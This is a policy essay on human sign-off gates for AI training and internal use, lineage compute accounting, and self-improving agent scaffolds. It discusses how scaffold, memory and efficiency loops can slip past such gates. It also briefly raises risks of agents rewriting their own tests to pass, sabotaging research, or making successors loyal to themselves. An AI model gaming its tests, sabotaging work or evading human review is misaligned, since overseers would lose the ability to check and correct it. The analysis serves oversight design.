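The three tests illustrate a more general tradeoff between making a limit concrete and keeping it close to the danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. The interviewers asked about red lines for automated AI research, and in some interviews about the 2024 statement that AI should not improve itself without human approval. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that worries people. For example, a developer can make dangerous progress while staying below a set number of operations. A test based on whether a run produces "a more capable model"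 is closer to the danger, but two honest people can disagree about whether a given run qualifies.

Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce such a line. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another objection was that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless.

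These doubts are serious, and they come from a group in which 20 of 25 researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But participants were split on red lines, so the study doesn't show that researchers reject them. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting. The sample was small and not random (182 researchers received invitations), one person developed the coding of the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

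One former frontier-lab researcher in the study described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A threshold of 10^25 operations is crude, but it is harder to get around than a rule based on a run's purpose. A manager under pressure can easily argue that a run is for maintenance, but can't easily argue that a run of 3 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold.

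A gate also needs less precision than the red lines the participants had in mind. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". Crossing the line at a launch gate only means that someone must decide whether the run can start. If the line is too low, harmless runs are delayed a few hours until someone signs off, which is a much smaller burden than a ban on harmless research. If it is too high, some runs that should have been reviewed go ahead without review, but their weights still have to pass the promotion gate before they can be used for any work.

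An imperfect line is therefore worth having, as long as the developer keeps revising it and logs the jobs it exempts. The log would partly satisfy the participants who preferred reporting, and it would show whether jobs just below the line were becoming suspiciously common.

### Splitting a run, and counting by lineage

Developers could avoid a per-job threshold by dividing the work. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and the threshold is 10^25. The company divides the run into four jobs of 0.75 × 10^25 operations each, and each job after the first starts from the previous job's checkpoint. The final model is practically the same as if the company had trained it in one run, but none of the jobs needs human authorization.

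Counting operations cumulatively across a lineage closes this gap. Each checkpoint's running total is the total for the weights it started from plus the operations used by the job that produced it. The launch gate applies when a job would push this total over the threshold. The authorizer then approves the lineage up to a stated ceiling, here 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Job | Operations in the job | Running total | Under a per-job threshold | Under lineage accounting |
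|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 × 10^25 | 0.75 × 10^25 | No signature | No signature |
| 2 | 0.75 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No signature | Signature needed, with a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 0.75 × 10^25 | 2.25 × 10^25 | No signature | Within the ceiling |
| 4 | 0.75 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No signature | Within the ceiling |
| 5 (added later) | 0.75 × 10^25 | 3.75 × 10^25 | No signature | New signature needed |

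Because the total never goes down, every later job in the lineage would need its own signature if there were no ceiling, even an adapter that takes 10^21 operations. A ceiling of 3.1 × 10^25 would leave room for a thousand such adapters, while a second large run would still need approval. The same accounting covers reinforcement learning, which starts from a pretrained model and inherits its total. A job that restarts after a crash is not a new run, because the count continues.

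A merged model's total must count any training the original models share only once. Suppose a base model has a total of 0.8 × 10^25 and two fine-tuned versions each add 0.15 × 10^25. Each version then totals 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Merging them gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25, made up of the base training and both additions, so the merged model needs a signature.

Distillation is harder to classify because the new model starts from fresh weights and inherits none of its teacher's. If the count leaves out the teacher's training, a developer can pass on much of a large model's ability in a small training run that nobody has to authorize. If the count includes it, even a tiny model with a frontier teacher exceeds the threshold. Including it is safer, since a cheap model that does research nearly as well as its teacher lets a company run many more copies. This case is plausible,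 as a participant in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to hold back their largest models and distil them into cheaper ones.

Lineage accounting doesn't help with the 700 small experiments, because the larger nanochat model inherited their code but none of their weights. Experiments like these need a separate budget, such as the cap on a batch.

European law already counts training compute cumulatively. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes whatever the same company does to the model afterwards. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification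 uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Neither part of this approach fits the two gates well. After a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could add almost 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and stay below the one-third threshold. And if a company trains its model A further until it becomes a much better researcher, B, the two count as one model under the guidelines. That helps when adding up compute, but B has to count as a new model at a promotion gate.

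### When does a company adopt new weights?

Storing weights doesn't involve using them, although a stored model can be stolen. Evaluation uses them in a narrow sense, since the results inform only decisions about that model. When staff or agents use the model for internal research, its output helps shape the next model. Release gives outsiders access, and some of them may use the model for their own AI research.

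For a rule about self-improvement, the adoption that matters is internal research use, which begins when anyone first relies on the new weights' output to develop another model. That includes using the new weights to write training code, choose experiments, produce training data, grade another model's answers or act as the teacher in distillation, although a company might describe any of the last three as part of a training job rather than as use of a model.

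Evaluating a new model can also turn into using it. In Anthropic's speed test, for instance, a new model produces faster training code. If engineers copy that code into the company's real training software instead of discarding it after the test, the new weights have contributed to their successor before anyone adopted them. A developer could prevent this by keeping the products of a test out of other work until the authorizer has signed off on the new weights.

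Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that companies may also use internal models in departments such as personnel or law. A promotion gate aimed only at self-improvement could exempt this work. Requiring a signature before any internal work would be simpler, because an auditor can more easily see that a model is running on the company's servers than what each employee does with it. Also, a model that staff use for general programming may well edit training code.

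Authorization also has to start before training ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes "several snapshots" entering provisional internal use and evaluation late in training, with increasingly broad uptake. OpenAI likewise used a version of GPT-5.5 internally before the model was final. If the authorizer approved only the finished weights, employees could already have been relying on earlier versions for weeks. She would have to approve each snapshot before its first use for work, which is manageable for several snapshots but not for [a constant stream of them](#).

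Requiring authorization only at public release would be too late. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. One reason was that computing power is scarce, and a company may earn more by using it for its own research than for serving customers.

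The law is less settled on internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A company could try to claim either exemption for a model that only does AI research, the kind of model that the promotion gate most needs to cover.

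## Can AI improve itself without passing either gate?

Neither gate applies while a company keeps using model A with its weights unchanged. The company therefore needs no signature to improve the scaffold (many researchers call it the harness), which is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and the code that coordinates several agents. If A's agents could make themselves much better researchers by rewriting that software, the self-improvement cycle could run without a human decision and without the company breaking the rule. The rule thus depends on the engineering claim that the dangerous cycle requires a change of weights.

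### Five ways to get more out of the same weights

A better scaffold reduces the work the model has to do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding a feature to a large codebase. Without help, the model must keep the code's structure, the project's conventions and the state of the work in its prompt, where it easily loses track of them. A good scaffold supplies notes on the project, enforces the right format for each tool, runs the steps in order and handles failures. This helps AI research because so much of it is programming. An agent that programs better can also write a better scaffold.

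An agent builds up memory and skills without anyone redesigning its scaffold. Memory stores facts from earlier sessions, and a skill is a written procedure that the agent can reuse. A research agent with a good memory doesn't repeat an experiment that failed last month, so this gain also helps its later research. But the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, limits how many stored facts and procedures it can use at a time. Chen and colleagues also mention "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers behave better from one campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method.

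A developer can also spend more computation on each answer by having the model draft, criticize and revise it, or try several approaches and keep the best. One study in the survey by Chen and colleagues found that this can work better than spending the same computation on a larger model. Another found that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as results from a test suite, and sometimes make it worse. Better answers help research, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next answer unless the agent saves something from it, and the company has to pay for the extra computation each time.

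Running more agents in parallel gets more research done per week, but *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a short proof that it does less for the quality of the best work. Picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the best single agent's limit sooner but never exceeds it. A majority vote can exceed that limit only if the agents fail on different tasks. In a test with 30 agents built on two Claude models, a majority failed on 23 of 55 programming tasks, including some that no agent solved. The test could not show whether agents from different companies would have more varied weaknesses.

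The fifth route is to use the chips more efficiently. If A's agents halve the compute needed to run A, the company can run twice as many copies on the same hardware, and those copies can look for further efficiency gains. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for better algorithms, whose discoveries have gone back into AI development infrastructure. Anthropic's speed test measures the same kind of skill on training code. The gains on any one program run out as it approaches the chip's speed limit.

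### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was the early demonstration that a scaffold can improve itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

The system began with one coding agent, made up of a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then gave the new version a coding test and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Keeping weaker versions mattered because the best agent descended from two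 versions that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary engineering changes, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. Some of the gain from multiple attempts comes from using more computation per answer.

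In one comparison, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote all the modifications, and progress tapered off quickly. The improved agents were therefore better at making further improvements, even though their weights had not changed. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement. The tests measured programming, not AI research, and people had fixed the tests and the rules for choosing parent agents.

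Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. The model solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. So a company can improve its scaffold while it uses A and give the improved version to B on B's first day. An authorizer at the promotion gate who had seen B tested only in a basic scaffold would badly underestimate what B could do with the improved one.

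### The 2026 successors

Several systems have built on this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change. A hyperagent can rewrite that step too, so it can improve its method of improvement. This made little difference on programming, where the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

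It made more difference on other tasks. The hyperagents' accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected a paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing system designed by people. The starting score is misleading, though, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the hyperagents had become better improvers in general. They took the improver, the part that writes the changes, after it had developed on paper review and robotics, and gave it 50 iterations to build an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original improver produced agents with a median score of zero, while the experienced one reached 0.62, even when it started from the original grading agent. It had built itself a tracker for past results and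 a memory of what had worked, and both were useful in the new subject.

But experience helped the hyperagents early on more than it raised their final scores. After 200 iterations of rewriting themselves, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

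Two later papers suggest why the gains might taper off. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), ten rounds of self-revision produced six accepted versions. The model was good at finding concrete faults in its scaffold, such as a missing report on whether a command had succeeded. A scaffold has a limited number of such faults, and the paper calls for longer runs to see what happens once they are fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that larger models, or models specialized in code, do not necessarily make better changes to their own scaffolds. A model must work out why the agent failed before it can write a useful fix, and that ability is in the weights.

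### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Surrounding software showed a much larger effect in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The weights were the same both times. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The model's reasoning effort also differed between the two scores. At maximum effort, the model scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. With effort set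 to "none", it scores 35.2% and 96.7%.

The comparison shows that a test in one harness can be a poor guide to what the same weights do in another. It does not show a model improving itself, because people designed both harnesses. The second harness also did not give Astra a new ability in any strong sense. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The second harness restored a memory that the model had learned to rely on and that the standard harness had removed. The puzzles also have fixed rules and a definite end, so a higher score on them is weak evidence about AI research.

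OpenAI had tried the same two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Putting its results beside Astra's gives a rough idea of how much depends on the weights:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and condensed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% to 99.9% (at high or maximum effort) |

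TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their scores in the plain harness, 7.8% and 62.7%. The better software roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games but left it far below Astra's score in the plain harness. The games differed, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern suggests that software determines how much of its ability a model can use, within limits set by the weights.

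ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code, and the model built its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This is closer to self-improvement than the famous pair of scores, because the model made the tools itself and kept using them. But each set of tools was specific to one game, and ARC Prize does not report that building them made Astra better at building the next set.

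### Do scaffold gains level off?

If the gains from scaffolds run out while the weights stay fixed, sustained self-improvement needs new training, and the gates are in the right place. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, measures this most directly. In its system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, and either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains a small adapter for it.

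One task was to pick the right criminal charge out of 191 from a description of a Chinese court case. Scaffold changes alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and then progress stalled. Adding training raised it to 70.1%. Scaffold changes plus training also beat scaffold changes alone on the other two tasks, writing fast code for a chip and cleaning up genetic data. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training builds an intuition for the subject that no prompt or scaffold can supply.

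That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The system switched to training when the supervising model judged that progress had stalled, so nobody knows what a longer search for scaffolds would have found. The best version from the scaffold phase also relied on a conventional text classifier, a much simpler program that has to learn from examples. The agent therefore improved partly by training the classifier, even though the language model's weights didn't change.

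Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a more general argument. Call the quality of an agent's work *V*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that with weights *W* no scaffold can raise it above some ceiling *V\*(W)*. If the work starts at *V₀* and improves by *ηₜ* in round *t*, all the improvements together can't exceed the room available:

*η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V\*(W) − V₀*

Only new weights can raise an agent's ceiling. Without them, an agent that starts at 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.8 can gain at most 0.6, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must eventually shrink toward zero.

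The inequality does not determine the path to the ceiling. The agent might gain 0.01 a round for ten rounds and then jump by 0.3 when it writes itself a new tool. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suspect this can happen because a new tool enlarges the set of changes the agent can make. They conclude that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way there. The ceiling is an assumption of the argument, which does not establish how high it is. That height matters for a safety rule because a ceiling would offer little protection if A could do dangerous research in the best possible scaffold.

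Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' measurements are consistent with their argument but don't confirm it. When Claude Sonnet revised its own solutions to 55 programming tasks, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first round of revision to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the tasks still unsolved in later rounds were fewer and harder, which would shrink the gains even if there were no ceiling. The amount of code changed also declined over the course of 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, much as it did for human programmers before AI tools existed. The researchers describe, but have not run, an experiment that could settle the matter by holding the model fixed and giving it better and better scaffolds, from no tools up to tools that it writes and keeps.

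The choice of model had a much clearer effect. Sonnet solved 85 to 89% of the same tasks, and the smaller Claude Haiku solved 44 to 49%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Xue and Yang, in which a model designed its own improvement process. That process beat ones people had laid out in advance when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was medium. Self-improvement through the scaffold seems to help most just after a company has adopted better weights.

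### What models of an intelligence explosion assume

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, better software could produce still better software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. They consider the months it takes to train a new model a possible bottleneck, but one with workarounds.

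The research group Forethought examines that bottleneck in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts from an estimate that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises that number to six, because a developer has to use one doubling to make training twice as fast. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

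A second calculation assumes that AI suddenly takes over all AI research and that a training run still lasts 100 days. In one version, better algorithms take effect only through continuous retraining, which uses half of the computing power. In the other, they take effect immediately, like better prompts, better tool use and cheaper ways of running a model. Under one set of assumptions, capabilities become infinite (a sign that the calculation is no longer realistic) after about 16 months with retraining and about 5 months without it.

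The faster result for a loop with frozen weights assumes that improvements that need no training keep coming at the same rate as improvements that do. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the calculation can't show that such a loop would be faster or more dangerous than one with training. Forethought presents the work as a rough note and says it is less confident than usual in the method. It leaves open the possibility that lower running costs and improvements made after training could allow very fast progress without training from scratch.

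Elsewhere Forethought argues that the main driver of a software explosion depends on better training data, which AI will have to produce for itself once it surpasses human experts. A frozen model can look up such data but can't absorb it as it would in training. If Forethought is right, the main driver of a software explosion requires training runs, which have to pass the launch gate.

The claim behind the rule seems more likely true than false, at least over the long run. Every system tested so far made its largest scaffold gains when it started from a very simple scaffold, and the stronger results came with stronger models. But the best evidence for a plateau is one company's preprint, and nobody has shown that the plateau lies below the level at which AI research becomes dangerous.

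### The control-theory argument for a human break

Another argument for the gates doesn't depend on how large the gains are. Control engineers call a system closed-loop if its results affect what it does next, like a heater with a thermostat, and open-loop if they don't, like a heater on a timer. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this distinction to AI. An open-loop AI can carry out a plan but can't get better at it by observing the results. Someone else has to improve it, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the improvement is wanted. The essay draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where a device that retaliates automatically is potentially far more dangerous than a system in which a person makes the final decision.

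Its author proposes to restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without going through a training process with a human in the loop. This is close to the two-gate rule and, as the author admits, has the same weakness, since a model whose weights never change can still close the loop through its memory. Two open-loop systems can also form a closed one, for instance when one agent writes code and another sends back test results. The author still thinks the restriction would make people perhaps 20% safer, though this figure is a guess.

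A reader of the essay proposed a narrower definition that is more useful here, in which a loop closes only when some evaluation of the results feeds back into the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this definition because it uses test scores to choose which agents produce descendants, while a chatbot that only rereads its earlier replies does not. A person who approves only changes to weights doesn't interrupt the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop. To interrupt it, someone would have to review the test scores and approve the next version before it is used.

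Another reader noted that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these controllers safe by limiting how far and how fast they may move each setting, and nobody approves individual adjustments. A self-improving scaffold could work under similar limits and need a person's approval only to exceed them.

### Which loops the gates catch, and what a scaffold gate would add

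| Loop | Launch gate | Promotion gate | Gate on major scaffold changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designs and trains its successor, B | Catches it | Catches it | Adds little |
| Agents find better training methods | Catches it when a large run uses them | Catches the resulting model | Adds little |
| Agents train an adapter for themselves, as in *SIA* | Catches it only if small jobs count | Catches it | Adds little |
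| Agents rewrite their own scaffold | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if small changes add up |
| Agents accumulate memory and skills | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the gate measures results |
| More computation per answer, or more agents | Misses it | Misses it | Mostly misses it |
| Agents make A cheaper to run | Misses it | Misses it | Mostly misses it |

The gates cover the feedback loops that can raise the limit of a model's capability, including the one in which research ideas saved up between runs go into the next model, but not the loops that bring a model closer to its limit or increase the number of copies at work. The loops they don't cover are less dangerous if the current model is a mediocre researcher, but the danger is serious if it can already do most of the research. A better scaffold and twice as many agents could then speed up the design of its successor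 well before anyone reviews a proposal to train it.

Current safety practice has the same gap. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that developers do test their models in strong scaffolds, but mostly schedule new tests around training events, such as the end of a run. A scaffold can therefore change greatly between two runs without prompting new tests.

A gate on major scaffold changes would help, but "major" is hard to define. A scaffold is ordinary code, and at a company like Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and changes it all the time. No count of operations separates a large change from a small one. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in two weeks, or about six a day. One person could just about review those, but not the versions from every team in a large company. Each change, such as a more precise editing tool, would also be harmless by itself and important only in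 combination with others.

Measuring the whole system would be more practical. Suppose an authorizer approves A, which solves 40% of a fixed set of research tasks in the company's best scaffold. The company then repeats the test every two weeks with whatever scaffold, memory and skills the agents are using by then. If the score passes 50%, the agents go back to the approved version until the authorizer has signed for the new one. It wouldn't matter which small change raised the score. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, the share of tasks that an agent can solve in at least one of several attempts, since this shows whether it can now do things it couldn't do before.

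The test would have to stay beyond the agents' control because, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn, an agent that can rewrite its own tests can pass them without improving. In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the hyperagents change the tests or the rule for choosing parents, partly for safety. They also tried letting the system change that rule, and they describe the early results as promising enough to pursue. A company that adopted a scaffold gate should require a signature for any change that gives the system this kind of control, however small the change, because it removes the point where a person could still interrupt the loop.

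The tasks would also need replacing regularly, because a test on which A already scores 99% can't measure further improvement. Astra, for example, went from 62.7% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a change of harness.

Even a good test of this kind would leave part of the gap open. If A's agents halve the computing power needed to run A, each copy will score the same as before, but the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Limiting that would take a cap on the number of agents doing AI research or on the amount of work they do, since a cap on their chips alone would still allow more copies as A became more efficient.

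## How much does a gate slow the cycle of improvement?

A gate slows self-improvement when the authorizer refuses, but her review also takes time when she approves. At an ordinary promotion gate, that time is short. If she spends three days reviewing a model that took four months to build, the cycle becomes 2.5% longer, so most of the slowing has to come from refusals.

Suppose she turns down one model in five, each refusal leads to 60 days of repairs, and repaired models fail as often as new ones. A model is then refused 0.25 times on average before it passes, which adds 15 days to the average cycle. A fixed wait of 15 days for every model would slow the company by the same amount, but the company would then use the faulty models unrepaired.

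### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a promotion gate that consists only of delay. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with possible extensions. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's period starts when training ends. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that the company may lengthen its own period over time, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

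How much the 14-day wait slows Anthropic depends on how long it would have waited anyway. If it would have tested a finished model for ten days before giving it research work, the rule adds only four days. It might add nothing if late-training snapshots, like those of Claude Opus 4.6, don't count as new models, because researchers could keep using one while waiting for the final weights.

Besides waiting periods, Amodei's legislative plan would require companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, still thinks the proposed waiting periods are "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

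A wait that applies only to public release would not slow the cycle of improvement inside the company, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such a wait as pacing.

### A nine-month lag, or less computing power for research

*How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes a much longer wait. Companies could not use a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, which is about 20 times Anthropic's period. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society time to react. The lag would also postpone the point at which AI systems can sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

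Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, which is a problem for Anthropic's exemption too. For example, research on better ways to supervise a strong model is safety research, but it may also produce a more capable successor.

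As an alternative to the lag, the group proposes that a company reserve at least 70% of its computing power for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that normally uses half its computing power for capability research, and assumes that the speed of this research rises with the square root of its computing power. Under these assumptions, a cut from 50% to 5% makes capability research about 3.2 times slower. If the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing power would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the slowdown is only about 2.2 times.

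Limits on computing power slow short and long cycles in roughly the same proportion, while a fixed lag slows short ones more. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the lag similarly allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. By the group's reasoning, this is an advantage of the lag, because extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research.

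Still, the group would prefer a rule that caps each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model, slowing down is not enough, and the company needs to withdraw the model. Two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, are more pessimistic about such judgements. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the delay is the only part of a gate that works as intended. But a delay can't keep a dangerous model out of research permanently, so it helps only if people use the time to find the danger or prepare for it.

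### Generations per year

A simple calculation shows when a delay matters. Let *T* be the number of days from the moment a model starts research to the moment its successor finishes training. If the successor then waits *d* days before it starts research, the number of generations per year is

365 / (*T* + *d*)

| Wait after training | Generations per year, 120-day cycle | Generations per year, 20-day cycle |
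|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Nine months | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by about a tenth when a cycle takes 120 days, but by about 40% when it takes 20 days. A 90-day wait limits a company to about four generations a year, however fast its research becomes. A company with a 20-day cycle gets through six times as many generations as one with a 120-day cycle if neither has to wait, but only about twice as many if both have to wait 90 days.

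Anthropic's place in this table is hard to determine. Three of its models finished training between July and October 2026. If each had helped to build the next, a cycle would take roughly 40 days, but the company may have trained them in parallel. With a four-month cycle, a 10% reduction is small compared with the near-doubling of pace that METR measured. The 14-day rule is therefore better understood as a precaution against much shorter cycles than as a strong limit on current ones.

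Delays at the launch gate also count toward *d*, whether the authorizer takes a week to approve a training run or the company postpones it by six weeks, as Anthropic has done with its next pretraining run.

### What the older model does during the wait

The calculation assumes that research stops while the new model waits. In practice, the company's current model, A, keeps working while its successor, B, sits in storage. If B would do research twice as fast as A, then A completes 45 days' worth of B's work during a 90-day wait, and the company loses only the other 45 days. More generally, if B is *k* times as fast as A, a wait of *d* days costs the company

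*d* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If model A keeps doing the research while its successor, B, awaits authorization, a 90-day wait delays progress by about eight days if B is only 10% faster than A, and by 81 days if B is ten times as fast. The delay is therefore short after an ordinary upgrade and almost as long as the wait itself after a very large one, which is when people most need time to study the new model.

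The formula stops working when the wait is so long that A can finish the research for the next model, C, before B is authorized for use. Suppose a 120-day cycle consists of 30 days of research at B's speed and 90 days of training. A would need 60 days for the same research, so however long the wait for B, the company would build C without it and finish at most 30 days later.

The effect on a fast cycle is larger. Suppose each model does research twice as fast as the last, each successor takes twice as much work, and research takes up the whole cycle, so the ungated cycle always has the same length. If it takes 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves 2.2 generations a year rather than the 1.7 in the table. If it takes 20 days, the wait leaves 6.4 rather than 3.3, because the company keeps building new models with the help of models that are one or two generations old. The ceiling of four a year disappears,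 but the wait still removes about two-thirds of the generations that the 20-day cycle would otherwise produce.

Gan's more detailed model also suggests that a lag delays progress by less than its own length. In his scenario, companies have to do research with models from 21 months earlier, which delays progress by at most 12 months. The delay is shorter than the lag because companies can still use the older models and their computing power keeps growing.

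Training runs can also overlap with the wait. A company might start training C, which A designed, on the day B finishes. New models would then appear as often as before, so counting them would not reveal that the wait still delays B's contribution to later models. If the wait is 90 days, B's ideas may miss C and first appear in D.

### Saved-up ideas and larger steps

During a wait, A's agents keep finding better training methods, and the company keeps installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses Gan's model, points out that a company that slows down reaches each later capability level with more computing power than it would have had at full speed. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows by about 5% during a 14-day wait and about 40% during a 90-day wait.

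The next training run can use all the ideas and chips that accumulate during a delay. If they accumulate at the same rate with or without a gate, halving the number of new models each year doubles the improvement from one model to the next and leaves the yearly rate of progress unchanged. A gate slows progress only to the extent that it keeps better models from doing research or holds back improvements that ongoing work needs. It may also make the authorizer's job harder, because she can infer less about a new model from the previous one's behaviour when the two differ more.

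Gan's model divides the danger into state hazard, the risk per month of operating an AI model of a given capability, and step hazard, the risk of moving to a more capable one. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed, so in Gan's model one step of twice the size is exactly as risky as two ordinary steps. This seems to understate the risk of large steps, since taking two smaller ones would let people test the AI in between and stop if they found something wrong.

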